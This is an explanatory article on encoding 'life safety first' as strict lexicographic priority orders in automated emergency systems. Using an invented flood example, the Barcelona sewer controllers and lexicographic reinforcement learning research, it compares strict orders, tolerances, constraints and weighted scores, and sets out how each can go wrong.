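# Putting life safety before efficiency in automated emergency systems: strict priority orders and how they go wrong

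## What it means to put life first

Emergency responders put life safety first, protecting people before buildings, budgets or normal service. Software now does part of that work. It adjusts floodgates, sends earthquake alerts to phones, plans evacuation routes and drives taxis through streets where firefighters are at work. Its designers often want it to follow the same ranking, so they have to turn a principle that trained people apply with judgement into a rule that a computer can apply to numbers. More than one rule fits the principle, and the rules can lead to very different decisions in the same emergency.

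### The priorities of incident command

In the United States, the ranking is part of the doctrine of incident command, the standard method by which fire services, police and other agencies organise their response to an emergency. *Overall Priorities*, a page from a Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) training course for responders, ranks life safety first, incident stabilization second and property preservation third. Stabilising an incident means stopping it from getting worse, for example by containing a fire. FEMA's *NIMS Guiding Principles* uses almost the same wording: "saving lives, stabilizing the incident, and protecting property and the environment". NIMS, the National Incident Management System, is the framework that American agencies share for planning and running a response. It remains in force, and a federal statute and a presidential directive require the Department of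 the Interior to use and comply with it, according to the department's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01*.

Life comes first in every version of the list, but what follows it varies. FEMA's (2019) announcement of a new edition of the National Response Framework, its guide to national disaster response, listed saving lives, then protecting property and the environment, then meeting basic human needs. A working draft of the *National Response Framework* (FEMA, 2015) had placed property ahead of stabilising the incident. An experienced commander would hardly notice the difference, but it could change a decision made by software that applies the ranks literally.

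FEMA also warns its trainees that the priorities "are not a set of steps". Responders often pursue all three aims at once rather than finishing every life-saving task before they begin to stabilise the incident. A crew that shuts off a leaking gas main is stabilising the incident and saving lives with the same action. The ranking therefore determines which aim matters most when two compete. It does not specify how much property a commander should sacrifice for a very small reduction in the danger to people, so commanders decide that on the spot.

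Other fields also have rules that put life first. In 2017 an ethics commission of the German transport ministry published 20 guidelines for automated driving. According to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines*, a key requirement is that the vehicles put the protection of human life above all else. A summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, says the commission would accept damage to property before injury to people and gives human life top priority "in hazardous situations".

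Goulburn-Murray Water (GMW), which runs large reservoirs in the Australian state of Victoria, ranks four priorities in its *Flood Operations Policy*. The first is the structural integrity of the dam, because a failure would be catastrophic. The second is to reduce the risk to human life downstream "as far as practicable", the third is to have a full reservoir at the end of the flood, and the fourth is to reduce flood damage to property, livestock and the environment. Protecting the dam also protects lives, since a collapse would drown people, but the first two priorities can still conflict when a release that relieves the dam raises the river around houses below it. GMW's staff apply the list themselves and can use discretion over what is practicable, whereas a program has only the discretion that someone has written into it.

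### Four options in an invented flood

Suppose a computer controls the response to a flood on a river above a town. It has four options and an estimate of two quantities for each. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Option | Expected deaths | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A: carry on as normal | 0.5 | nothing |
| B: send an alert | 0.1 | $2m |
| C: send an alert and evacuate | 0.02 | $40m |
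| D: evacuate and cut power to the region | 0.0199 | $400m |

Expected deaths are an average over many floods of the same kind, so 0.5 means one death for every two such floods. Deaths and cost are the controller's two objectives, the quantities it is designed to keep low. Its actions depend on how its designers combine them.

| Rule | Option chosen |
|---|---|
| Deaths first, cost only to break ties | D |
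| The same order, with a tolerance of 0.01 deaths | C |
| Lowest cost among options with at most 0.1 deaths | B |
| One score, at $10m per death | B |
| One score, at $1bn per death | C |
| Cost first, deaths only to break ties | A |

The rule in the top row is strict priority. Option x beats option y if x has fewer expected deaths, or if the two have exactly equal expected deaths and x costs less. Mathematicians call this ranking lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters agree. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives the general definition for lists of any length, in which the first entry that differs decides which list ranks higher. Its example is a small map on which some moves carry a 0.1 probability of an unsafe event. From one square, the best plan goes left because it is safer,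 giving up a large reward on the right. From another, both directions are equally safe, so the best plan goes right and collects the reward.

In the flood, D ranks above C under strict priority because its expected deaths are 0.0199, compared with 0.02 for C. The difference is 0.0001 expected deaths, or one death in ten thousand such floods, and D costs $360m more. That extra cost has no effect on the ranking. D would still rank first if it cost $360bn more, and even if the difference between the two estimates came from rounding in the flood model.

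A tolerance softens this by treating options within a set margin of each other on a higher objective as equally good, so that a lower objective can decide between them. Much of the technical literature calls this margin slack. Wray and Zilberstein, in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, describe it as allowing slightly less than the best value on a higher priority in order to improve a lower one. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a series of filters. The first filter keeps every option within the tolerance of the best on the first objective, the second applies the same test to the remaining options on the second objective, and so on. With a tolerance of 0.01 deaths, the first filter keeps every option with up to 0.0299 deaths. C and D both pass, and C is cheaper.

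With a margin below 0.0001, the controller still chooses D. From 0.0001 it chooses C, from 0.0801 it chooses B, and from 0.4801 it does nothing. A margin also makes the choice depend on which options are available. If the margin is 0.08 and D is removed from the table, C is the safest option at 0.02, B at 0.1 is just within the margin, and the controller chooses B. If D is put back, the margin extends only to 0.0999, so B is excluded and the controller chooses C, evacuating the town. Restoring D changes the choice even though the controller does not select D.

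A constraint sets a fixed limit, whereas a tolerance depends on the best available option. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a journey. A traveller with a tolerance accepts a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest possible one, while a traveller with a fixed threshold wants to arrive within 30 minutes. If the designers forbid anything above 0.1 expected deaths, the controller takes the cheapest remaining option, B. It gives no weight to safety beyond the limit, so it would choose B even if the safer C cost only a dollar more. Lowering the limit to 0.09 raises the cost from $2m to $40m. At 0.01 no option qualifies, so the controller cannot choose one during a flood.

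For that reason, Skalse and colleagues consider it an advantage of strict priority that designers don't need to know in advance what level of safety is attainable. Tercan and Prabhu use a hybrid in which the user sets a level for each objective except the last, and improvement beyond that level no longer counts. With a level of 0.1 deaths, the hybrid chooses B, as the constraint does. With an unattainable level of 0.01, it chooses D, the option with the fewest deaths.

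The remaining method is to add the objectives into a single score and choose the option with the lowest. A weight is an exchange rate that converts one objective into the units of another, here dollars per expected death. At $10m per death, A scores $5m, B $3m, C $40.2m and D about $400.2m, so the controller chooses B, sending an alert and leaving people in their homes. At $1bn per death, the scores are $500m, $102m, $60m and $419.9m, so it chooses C and evacuates. The switch from B to C comes at $475m per death, because C costs $38m more than B and prevents 0.08 more expected deaths. The controller would choose D, as the strict order does, only above $3.6 trillion per death.

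A less obvious limitation of weights, Tercan and Prabhu point out, is that a weighted sum can select only some of the options that no other option beats on every objective. Suppose the flood example also had an option E, a partial evacuation with 0.06 expected deaths at a cost of $30m. It is safer than B and cheaper than C, and a town council might well prefer it. But no weight selects E, because it beats B only when the weight is above $700m per death, and C is at least as good as E from $250m per death upwards. A limit of 0.07 expected deaths would select E.

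If the strict order is reversed, the controller compares costs first and chooses option A, doing nothing, because it is free, without ever comparing deaths. Apart from the order, the mathematics and the estimates for every option are the same as for the rule in the top row.

### Why designers want an order

Option D looks extreme, but strict priority still appeals to people, partly for moral and political reasons. A weight puts a price on life, and whoever sets it has to defend a figure in public, perhaps after people have died because it was $10m and not $500m. A strict order contains no such figure. Shakerinava and colleagues show what this means formally. The standard theory of rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, derives a single numerical score from a few axioms about preferences. One of them, continuity, is that for any good, middling and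 bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one. Somebody who refuses to trade safety against anything rejects that axiom for the worst outcome, because they consider any gamble with a chance of it worse than a safe result. Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other axioms can still be represented numerically, but this may take a list of scores compared in order, which in general no single score can replace.

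A strict order is also convenient, since anyone can state "lives first, then cost" in a sentence. Tercan and Prabhu observe that weights suit objectives that already share a unit, such as money. Designers usually face quantities such as money, time and carbon emissions, however, and finding sensible exchange rates between them takes expertise and preliminary work. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, likewise call an order a convenient way to express priorities and note that weighted sums often require considerable tuning. Skalse and colleagues give the example of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, in which a robot's duty not to harm people outranks its duty to obey them. They argue that there is no straightforward way to write such laws as a single score without sometimes rewarding the robot for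 putting a lesser law first.

A strict priority order is also easy to audit. An inspector who has the controller's estimates can check in a minute whether any rejected option had fewer expected deaths than the chosen one. With a weighted score, the inspector can check the addition but still has to argue about whether the weight is right. Human responders already work under a similar rule, since FEMA's *Determine Initial Priorities and Immediate Resource Requirements* tells them to document the priorities and objectives they set.

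The claim that an order puts no price on life is weaker if the order has a tolerance, as most practical orders would need to. Under a tolerance of 0.01 deaths, the controller may accept up to 0.01 extra expected deaths for any saving, even one dollar. There is still an exchange rate between expected deaths and money, but it varies from case to case and no one has to write it down. A strict order with no tolerance avoids this, but it spends $360m on a difference in expected deaths that may lie well within the error of the forecast.

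### The trigger

A strict order applied at all times would stop most systems from doing their jobs. If any reduction in expected deaths outranks every other aim, a reservoir's operator has to keep it empty, because that is when it protects best against floods, and a taxi's operator has to keep it in the depot, where it is least likely to hit anybody. Shakerinava and colleagues state the property as an axiom they call Safety First, under which any probability above zero of the critically unsafe outcome makes an option worse than every safe one. Some philosophers regard this treatment of tiny probabilities as a reason to reject strict priority altogether.

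Designers usually respond by adding a trigger, a condition that puts the emergency rule into force. On an ordinary day the system balances its objectives differently, and lives take strict priority once a predicted water level, a measured tremor or a detected collision crosses a set threshold. The German commission's phrase about hazardous situations has the same structure. So does GMW's practice, where people make the decision. GMW's reservoirs exist mainly to store water for customers, and the company considers releasing some before a flood only when it expects more inflow than the reservoir has room for and may need releases to pass the flood safely. Rainfall forecasts good enough for this decision generally arrive three or four days ahead. Even then, GMW considers how confident it is of recovering the water, because farmers depend on it.

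*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) formalizes such switching with priority orders that depend on conditions and allow slack, and tests it on a semi-autonomous driving problem. Rustagi and colleagues extend the idea by explicitly mapping every situation to a context and every context to an order. In their example, a car puts pedestrian safety first in a busy urban area and travel time first on a highway, where pedestrians are rare. In a construction zone, it puts avoiding uneven surfaces first, pedestrian safety second and speed last. That last ranking looks doubtful because people work on foot in construction zones, and it shows how easily a plausible order can rank life too low.

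The scheme makes safety depend less on the order and more on the map. A car that mistakes a crowded street for a highway will follow the highway order and give pedestrians a lower priority. Where two contexts overlap, as on a broken road surface in a city centre, Rustagi and colleagues also have to rank the contexts. When nobody has written the map by hand, they infer it statistically from a limited number of expert demonstrations, so the choice of order can itself rest on a guess. Switching between orders can also cause problems that no single order would cause alone. If designers work out the best behaviour for each context separately and then combine the results, the behaviour in one context may send the vehicle into a second, where the behaviour sends it straight back, and it never arrives. Their algorithm searches for such loops and removes them by revising the behaviour in the less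 important contexts first.

### Five ways to get the order wrong

A mis-specified order is a priority order that does not do what its designers meant. The fault can lie in any of five places:

- Wrong rank: a lesser objective stands above life, as when the flood controller compares costs first and lets the river rise because doing nothing is free.
- Wrong measure: the quantity that the system computes is a poor stand-in for lives, as when the controller counts drownings but omits the patients who die at home after option D cuts the power to their medical equipment.
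- Wrong trigger: the emergency rule comes into force too late, too early or not at all, perhaps because the forecast water level stays a few centimetres below the line while the real one passes it.
- Wrong tolerance: the margin is so narrow that rounding errors decide, or so wide that the controller treats a real difference in danger as a tie.
- Wrong scope: the system leaves out some of the people whom its decision endangers, as when the controller counts the residents of one town and sends the water down to the next.

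## Storm drains in Barcelona: a strict order inside a controller

Barcelona has almost 1,500 km of sewers that carry rainwater and waste water in the same pipes, according to *Hybrid Model Predictive Control Applied on Sewer Networks*. Heavy rain can bring more water than the treatment plants can take. Operators can hold some of the surplus in underground tanks and release some untreated into the sea, but any that remains floods the streets. In *Objective Prioritization Using Lexicographic Minimizers for MPC of Sewer Networks*, Ocampo-Martinez, Ingimundarson and colleagues (2008) applied a strict priority order to these choices in a case study of part of the network.

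### Planning ahead and replanning

The MPC in their title stands for model predictive control, a method in which a computer plans ahead repeatedly. Gauges in the network measure rainfall and water levels. The computer uses these measurements and a rain forecast to predict how the water would move under different gate and pump settings. It searches for the sequence of settings with the best predicted outcome over a fixed period, called the horizon, but applies only the first step. A few minutes later it plans again with new measurements and a new forecast, so it can correct a plan based on a poor forecast before carrying out much of it.

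How far ahead a controller should look depends on the network. Ocampo-Martinez, Puig and colleagues explain in *Application of Predictive Control Strategies to the Management of Complex Networks* that controllers for drinking water usually look 24 hours ahead, whereas the horizon for drains depends on how long sewage takes to travel through the pipes.

The computer has to test many plans in a short time, which rules out the most detailed equations for flow in open channels. Ocampo-Martinez, Puig and colleagues instead treat each district as a "virtual tank" and keep a running account of its water:

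v(k+1) = v(k) + Δt × (φ × S × P(k) + inflow − outflow − overflow)

Here v(k) is the volume in the district at step k, Δt is the step length, S is the district's area, P(k) is the rain intensity and φ is the ground absorption coefficient. Outflow is proportional to the volume in the tank. Overflow starts only when the volume exceeds a maximum, and it runs into another district or the environment. The underground tanks are simpler because they cannot overfill in the model, so a gate has to send any surplus elsewhere.

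The controller therefore computes volumes of water, which can be a poor measure of harm. If it simply adds up the overflow from every district, a cubic metre in a road underpass counts the same as a cubic metre in a park.

### The chain of optimisations

Ocampo-Martinez, Ingimundarson and colleagues find the best plan under a strict order by solving a sequence of problems with one objective each, a method known as sequential or preemptive lexicographic optimisation. Write f1 for the highest objective, f2 for the next and f3 for the one after that. The computer then works down the list:

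1. Find the lowest achievable value of f1, and call it f1*.
2. Find the lowest value of f2 among plans with f1 = f1*, and call it f2*.
3. Find the lowest value of f3 among plans with f1 = f1* and f2 = f2*.

The optimal value of each objective becomes a constraint on all later problems, so improving a lower-priority objective cannot worsen a higher-priority one. Replacing f1 = f1* with f1 ≤ f1* + 0.01 would let the first objective worsen by up to 0.01.

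In a hypothetical district, the treatment plant can take 20,000 cubic metres of water within the controller's planning horizon, the tank can hold 15,000 and the sea outfall can carry 25,000. The controller's first priority is preventing street flooding, followed by limiting discharge to the sea and then reducing wear on the gates.

| Water from the storm (m³) | Least street flooding (m³) | Least discharge to the sea, with that flooding fixed (m³) |
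|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 15,000 |
| 70,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 |

In the middle storm, many plans keep the streets dry. One of them sends 25,000 cubic metres to the sea and leaves most of the tank empty. The discharge problem rules out that plan in favour of filling the tank, and the controller then picks the schedule that moves the gates least. In the largest storm, some flooding is unavoidable, so a fixed rule of "no water in the streets" would leave the controller without a permissible plan. With the chain, the controller accepts 10,000 cubic metres of flooding as the least achievable and goes on to the remaining problems.

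Ocampo-Martinez and colleagues report important improvements in performance in the Barcelona case study. They also count it as an advantage that the method avoids the costly commissioning of a controller that uses weights to express priorities. The evidence comes from one part of one city's network, but engineers have used strict priority orders elsewhere. In *Economic zone data-enabled predictive control for connected open water systems* (2025), a controller first keeps the water in each branch within a desired zone and then minimises energy use without worsening that result. The traffic controller in *Distributed MPC-based Coordination of Traffic Perimeter and Signal Control* (2025) puts the capacity of an urban road network first and a separate objective for signal timing second.

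Strict priority works smoothly in these systems because plans often tie on the top objective. Street flooding cannot fall below zero, and in ordinary weather many plans reach zero. Any water level inside the desired zone is also as good as any other. The controller then uses the lower objectives to choose among the tied plans, with no need for a trigger. Two plans rarely have exactly the same number of expected deaths, however, which is why the strict order in the flood example led to spending $360m on a difference of 0.0001 expected deaths.

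The ties in a sewer also depend on treating the forecast as certain. According to *Stochastic Model Predictive Control and Sewer Networks* (2020), classical model predictive control assumes perfect knowledge of the rain that will enter the system. If the controller instead accounted for many possible storms, each with its own probability, nearly every plan would carry a slightly different risk of flooding, so ties would be rare. A strict order would then tend to keep the tanks as empty as possible all year.

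The controller in Taylor's *Convex Pollution Control of Wastewater Treatment Systems* (2025) minimises flooding and sewage overflow during rain, and pollution at other times.

### Replacing the chain with one large weight

The traditional alternative is to solve a single problem whose score is a weighted sum of the objectives. The controller in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control and Sewer Networks* gives the highest priority to the flow into the sea, then to the flow to the treatment plant, and the lowest to changes in the control settings. Their weights are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.01 respectively. A reader can't recover the ranking from these weights alone, because the effect of a weight also depends on the units and usual size of the quantity it multiplies.

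An obvious shortcut is to make the top weight so large that nothing below it can compete. In the flood example, the threshold of $3.6 trillion per death comes from comparing the scores of options D and C, with w as the weight:

0.0199w + $400m < 0.02w + $40m

$360m < 0.0001w

w > $360m / 0.0001 = $3.6 trillion per death

For any finite list of options, we can find a large enough weight by dividing the largest difference in cost by the smallest difference in deaths, which here gives $4 trillion. But a gate can stop at any position, so a controller may have to compare plans that differ by a millionth of a death or less. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues show in *Lexicographic Descent* that a large enough weight will put any particular pair of options in the right order, but that in general no finite weight does so for every pair.

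Very large weights also cause problems in the arithmetic. Measuring cost in millions of dollars would turn the weight of $3.6 trillion per death into 3.6 million, but the proportions within the score would stay the same. At that weight, option C's 0.02 expected deaths add $72bn to the score and its cost adds $40m. A solver, the program that searches for the lowest score, stops when its answer is accurate enough. If it stops at one part in a million, the score may be off by $72,000, and it can't reliably choose between two equally safe plans that differ by $50,000. If the difference in deaths between C and D were a thousand times smaller, the weight would have to be $3,600 trillion and the same relative error would be about $72m. The controller would still put safety first, but it could no longer tell whether to avoid a $40m evacuation that saved nobody.

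A huge weight can also make the lowest score harder to find. Many solvers search for it by repeatedly stepping downhill, and the weight makes the slope extremely steep in some directions and almost flat in others. Steps short enough for the steep directions make hardly any progress along the flat ones. Penlington and colleagues warn that solvers become numerically unstable as a result. This does not happen in every system. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) reports using weights of up to 100 million with no solver failures and almost no change in the number of iterations.

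Each stage of the chain minimises one objective in that objective's own units, so the chain avoids the problem of scale. But it protects against errors in the estimates no better than a huge weight does.

### When a finite weight is exact

A controller only needs its score to rank the right plan first, not to rank every pair of plans correctly, and sometimes an ordinary weight is enough for that. Hajieghrary and colleagues at the automated-trucking company Torc Robotics investigated when it is enough. Their answer depends on the shape of the score's penalty for breaking a rule.

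Suppose a street is flooded and pumping costs $1,000 for each centimetre the water drops. An absolute-value penalty, also called a hinge, is proportional to the water's depth. If the penalty is $900 per centimetre, the controller leaves the water there because pumping costs more. If it is $1,100 or anything higher, the controller pumps until the street is dry, as it would under a strict order.

Now suppose the penalty is w times the square of the depth. Squared penalties are popular because they are smooth, which suits many solvers, but they become very weak near zero. At a depth of h centimetres, lowering the water reduces the penalty by 2wh dollars per centimetre. The controller stops pumping when this rate equals the cost of pumping, at 2wh = 1,000, which leaves a depth of 500/w centimetres. That is half a centimetre when w is 1,000 and 0.0005 cm when w is a million, and some water remains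 for any finite w.

Hajieghrary and colleagues prove general versions of both results for convex problems. Convexity means, roughly, that a blend of two permissible plans is also permissible and never scores worse than the same blend of their scores. The $1,000 in the street example is called a multiplier, the rate at which the rest of the score would improve if the rule were relaxed slightly. With squared penalties, no finite weight reproduces the strict order when a rule is exactly at its limit and its multiplier is above zero, meaning that obeying the rule worsens the rest of the score. For large weights, the remaining violation is approximately the multiplier divided by twice the weight, so a weight ten times larger only reduces the violation to about a tenth.

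Hajieghrary and colleagues give a geometric test for whether weights reproduce the strict order under absolute-value penalties. Each plan is a point, with one axis for each objective. Minimising a weighted sum is like pushing a flat sheet, tilted according to the weights, towards lower scores until it touches the last of the points. The weights reproduce the strict order if the sheet comes to rest on the point that the chain selects. Under squared penalties, the sheet would have to stand completely upright to touch that point, which would take an infinite weight. Under absolute-value penalties and linear rules, the suitable weights form a region with flat sides, and a computer can quickly check whether given weights lie inside it. The researchers compared this check with direct solutions of 1,000 random problems, and the two agreed at every decisive test point.

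One of their examples shows that the higher rule doesn't always need the larger weight. A planner chooses two numbers between 0 and 10 and earns two points for each unit of the first and one for each unit of the second. The higher rule limits their sum to 8, and the lower rule limits the first number to 3. The chain selects 3 and 5, and so does a weighted sum with any two weights above 1, even if the higher rule has a weight of 2 and the lower one a weight of 50. Because the planner can satisfy both rules at once, the penalty for a violation only has to exceed the points the violation would earn. Relative weights do matter when two objectives conflict, as deaths and cost do in the flood.

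The choice of penalty may matter little in practice, since half a thousandth of a centimetre of water is harmless. When Hajieghrary and colleagues switched from absolute-value to squared penalties in a driving simulator, violations of the lowest-ranked comfort rules increased, but they found no statistically distinguishable difference in violations at the safety levels.

### The cost of each method

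The chain takes more computing than a weighted sum. Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner has three tiers of rules, for safety, law and comfort, followed by an objective for driving performance, so the chain solves four problems every time it replans. In one set of simulations, it took a median of 10.85 seconds per planning step, compared with 1.14 seconds for the weighted sum. Their planner is meant to replan ten times a second, and both prototypes were far too slow for that. A sewer controller that replans every few minutes has much more time to solve several problems in a row.

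Weights save computing time, but someone has to find them and keep them up to date. Engineers commonly space them far apart, and Hajieghrary and colleagues started with 1,000 for safety, 100 for law and 10 for comfort. When they calculated suitable weights from recorded driving, the tiers' weights were nearly equal in nine of the eleven kinds of situation for which the calculation succeeded. In two situations where they could check the original weights closely, the comfort weight had to be at least about 89, not 10.

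The calculated weights also went out of date quickly. Across 14 kinds of driving situation, no single set of weights reproduced the strict order at every sampled moment of any episode. Weights that reproduced the order at one moment also did so at another in 85 of 219 comparisons. In one episode sampled every tenth of a second, only 9 of 82 sets still reproduced it at the next step. Weights tended to last longer when the same rules stayed at their limits. A storm also changes which limits matter, as tanks fill and gates open fully, so weights that engineers tune on one storm may fail to reproduce the order in the next. That would help explain why Ocampo-Martinez and colleagues found commissioning so expensive.

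Hajieghrary and colleagues also tried a compromise, solving the weighted problem first and running the chain only when a monitor found signs that the weights were no longer exact. This cut the median time to 6.10 seconds, but the monitor detected only 55% of such cases.

The chain has its own weakness when the problem isn't convex. A solver may stop at a plan that no small change can improve, even though a very different plan would be better, and the constraints pass that mistake down to every lower objective. Penlington and colleagues instead combine all the objectives into one score and gradually shrink the weights on the lower ones during the search. This did better than the chain in their driving case study, but it isn't guaranteed in general to find the best plan. The Barcelona controller avoids the difficulty because its problems are convex.

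Solving the problem exactly at every step does not guarantee the best result over time. In Hajieghrary and colleagues' simulations, the compromise controller did better than the full chain in nine of eleven scenarios, even when judged by the strict order, a result they label exploratory. They suggest that the chain is greedy, because it optimizes each plan without considering the situation in which the next one will start.

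The invented district could run into the same problem. In the storm of 50,000 cubic metres, the controller fills the tank to keep discharge to the sea at 15,000. Suppose another 55,000 cubic metres arrive just after the horizon ends, before the tank has had time to empty. The plant and the outfall can take only 45,000 together, so 10,000 cubic metres flood the streets. Sending an extra 10,000 to the sea during the earlier storm would have left room in the tank and kept the streets dry. The controller followed its priority order exactly in both storms, but limiting discharge to the sea in the first caused the flooding in the second.

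## Teaching a learning system to put safety first

The Barcelona controller plans with a model of how water moves through the sewers. Where nobody has a good enough model, engineers can use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action. A strict priority order is harder to impose on such a program than on a planner, because the program must learn which actions are safe while it is learning to put safety first.

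### One table per objective

Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with a row for every situation, or state, and a column for every action. Each entry, or Q-value, estimates the total future reward from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step, the program moves the entry for state s and action a towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × highest Q-value in the next state)

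Here r is the reward the system received, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári adapted this method to ranked objectives in 1998. Later papers describe their algorithm slightly differently. Tercan and Prabhu say it caps each objective's value at a set threshold, while Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of their own 2022 algorithm, with a tolerance of zero. The two descriptions agree if the thresholds are too high for any value to reach, which leaves a strict order.

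In the 2022 version, the program keeps a separate table for each objective: Q1 for the highest, Q2 for the next, and so on. To choose an action in state s, it runs the available actions through the same series of filters as in the flood example, one per objective:

Keep action a if Qi(s, a) ≥ (highest Qi(s, a′) among the remaining actions) − τ

The margin τ is the tolerance. If several actions survive the last filter, the program picks one of them at random.

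Suppose a program that sets a floodgate has learned these values, which are invented:

| Gate setting | Q1: minus expected deaths | Q2: minus cost in $m |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | −0.500 | 0 |
| Quarter open | −0.025 | −3 |
| Half open | −0.020 | −5 |
| Fully open | −0.018 | −40 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, the first filter keeps every setting with a safety value of at least −0.028, so it removes only the closed gate. The second filter then selects the quarter-open gate, the cheapest of the three remaining settings.

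The program can't learn the two tables independently. The update for Q2 uses the highest cost value in the next state. If the update considered every action there, it could use the value of closing the gate an hour from now, because closing it is free, even though the safety filter won't allow it. Skalse and colleagues therefore restrict the update for each objective to the actions that pass the filters for all higher-priority objectives.

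Skalse and colleagues prove that the program will eventually learn the policy that a strict order prescribes, but the conditions are demanding. The program must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the tolerance must be above zero but smaller than any real difference between two actions' values. With a tolerance of zero, estimation errors would decide between equally safe actions, because learned values are never exact. But designers generally don't know the smallest real difference in advance, as the paper concedes.

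### How a small tolerance adds up

For larger tolerances, Skalse and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. Once learning has settled down, the policy falls short of the best achievable value on the first objective by at most

τ / (1 − γ)

The program may give up as much as the tolerance, τ, at every step, so with a discount of γ the maximum loss is the discounted sum τ + γτ + γ²τ + …, which equals τ / (1 − γ). With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount of 0.99, the maximum loss is 1, a hundred times the tolerance.

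If the first objective is measured in deaths, a margin of 0.01 deaths per decision can add up to one expected death with a discount factor of 0.99, and to ten with a discount factor of 0.999. Keeping the total to 0.01 expected deaths with a discount factor of 0.99 would require a margin of 0.0001. A margin that looks reasonable for a single decision about evacuating a town may be far too large for a program that resets a gate every few minutes.

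Most policies will lose less than the bound, but Skalse and colleagues show that it can't be lowered in general. Their example is a task with one state and two actions, where one action earns a small reward at every step and the other earns nothing. If the reward is no larger than the tolerance, the program treats the actions as equal and may forever choose the one that earns nothing.

The safety table doesn't show this loss because, in the lexicographic version of Q-learning, each entry assumes that the program will act as safely as possible from the next step onwards. The program won't do that if the tolerance lets it choose a more efficient but slightly less safe action. An inspector who checks the decisions one at a time would never find a shortfall of more than 0.01, even if the policy as a whole was losing 1. A strict order is easy to audit for a single decision, but auditing a long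 sequence also requires checking the total loss.

The same bound covers the second objective but not the third or any below it. A wider tolerance may allow an action that is nearly optimal on the first two objectives and arbitrarily bad on the third.

### The experiments of 2022

Skalse and colleagues tested three lexicographic learners. LDQN replaces the tables with neural networks, which can estimate values for far more states than a table can. LA2C and LPPO adjust the policy directly. They improve it on the first objective, then on the second, while a penalty stops performance on the first from falling more than a small tolerance below the level already reached.

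The researchers compared these with three algorithms that use fixed limits. RCPO keeps the average penalty for unsafe events below a ceiling. VaR_AC keeps the penalty below a ceiling with a probability of at least 95%, and AproPO is designed to keep both reward and penalty within set ranges. Each algorithm ran ten times in each of three small simulated environments.

In CartSafe, the program balances a pole on a moving cart and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. All the algorithms except VaR_AC learned fairly safe policies. LDQN earned the most reward of the fairly safe algorithms, about as much as ordinary learners that ignored safety. LA2C and LPPO reduced the cost more aggressively but earned less reward.

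GridNav is a large grid with a goal and a number of unsafe squares. At each step, there is a 10% chance that the program moves in a random direction. LDQN was the safest learner here but earned no reward. Skalse and colleagues don't explain why, but the random moves may be the reason. Any route near an unsafe square carries some chance of slipping into it, and under a strict priority order even a small increase in that chance can outweigh reaching the goal. LA2C and LPPO earned the highest rewards and were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC.

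In Intersection, the program drives a car through dense traffic. It earns a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. Every algorithm collided about as often as an agent that acted at random. Their rewards still rose during training, and LA2C and RCPO reached their destinations about as often as the ordinary learners.

Skalse and colleagues count this as a strength, writing that their algorithms "fail gracefully" by optimising the second objective when the first is too difficult. That is reasonable if the first objective is something like a smooth ride and the program can still do useful work without it, but not if the first objective is protecting people's lives. The car in Intersection became better at reaching its destination without becoming any better at avoiding collisions.

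The fault is that a lower objective breaks ties not only when actions are equally safe, but also when the program hasn't learned which is safer, since their estimated values then look much the same. For LA2C and LPPO, the penalty protects only the level of safety already reached, which here was no better than chance. An emergency system that can't distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones should hand control to a person or fall back on behaviour whose risks its designers know. A designer could require the learned policy to beat a random one on safety by a set amount before speed or cost has any influence. But that amount is a fixed limit, and one attraction of a strict order was that nobody had to choose one in advance.

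The guarantees also don't cover the learning period, as Skalse and colleagues state. The proof for the table-based method requires the program to keep repeating every dangerous action, and in the experiments LDQN chose one action in twenty at random. A floodgate controller could not train like this above a real town, so it would have to practise in a simulator. Its estimates of danger would then be only as accurate as the simulator.

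### Updates that leave higher objectives alone

Tercan and Prabhu found a more basic problem with learning tables when the designer sets thresholds. Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which assumes that the best action depends only on the current state, not on how the program reached it. Suppose a traveller who wants to arrive within 30 minutes comes to a fork between a fast toll road and a slow free one. Whether the free road is acceptable depends on how many minutes have already passed, which a table with one row per location doesn't record.

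They show that the resulting algorithms perform badly in a common type of task, in which the top objective is to reach a goal and the lower ones measure how good the route is. The program may never reach the goal, and so fail on its top objective.

Their alternative, the Lexicographic Projection Algorithm (LPA), changes the policy directly. The gradient of an objective is the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters so that the objective improves fastest. Suppose a policy has two parameters, safety improves fastest in the direction (1, 0), and speed improves fastest in the direction (−1, 2). Following the speed gradient would reduce safety, because its first component is negative. Removing that component, an operation called projection, leaves (0, 2), which still improves speed and, for a small enough step, leaves safety almost unchanged. LPA works on the most important objective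 that is still short of its threshold and uses projections to protect the objectives ranked above it. The designer can choose how cautiously LPA protects them.

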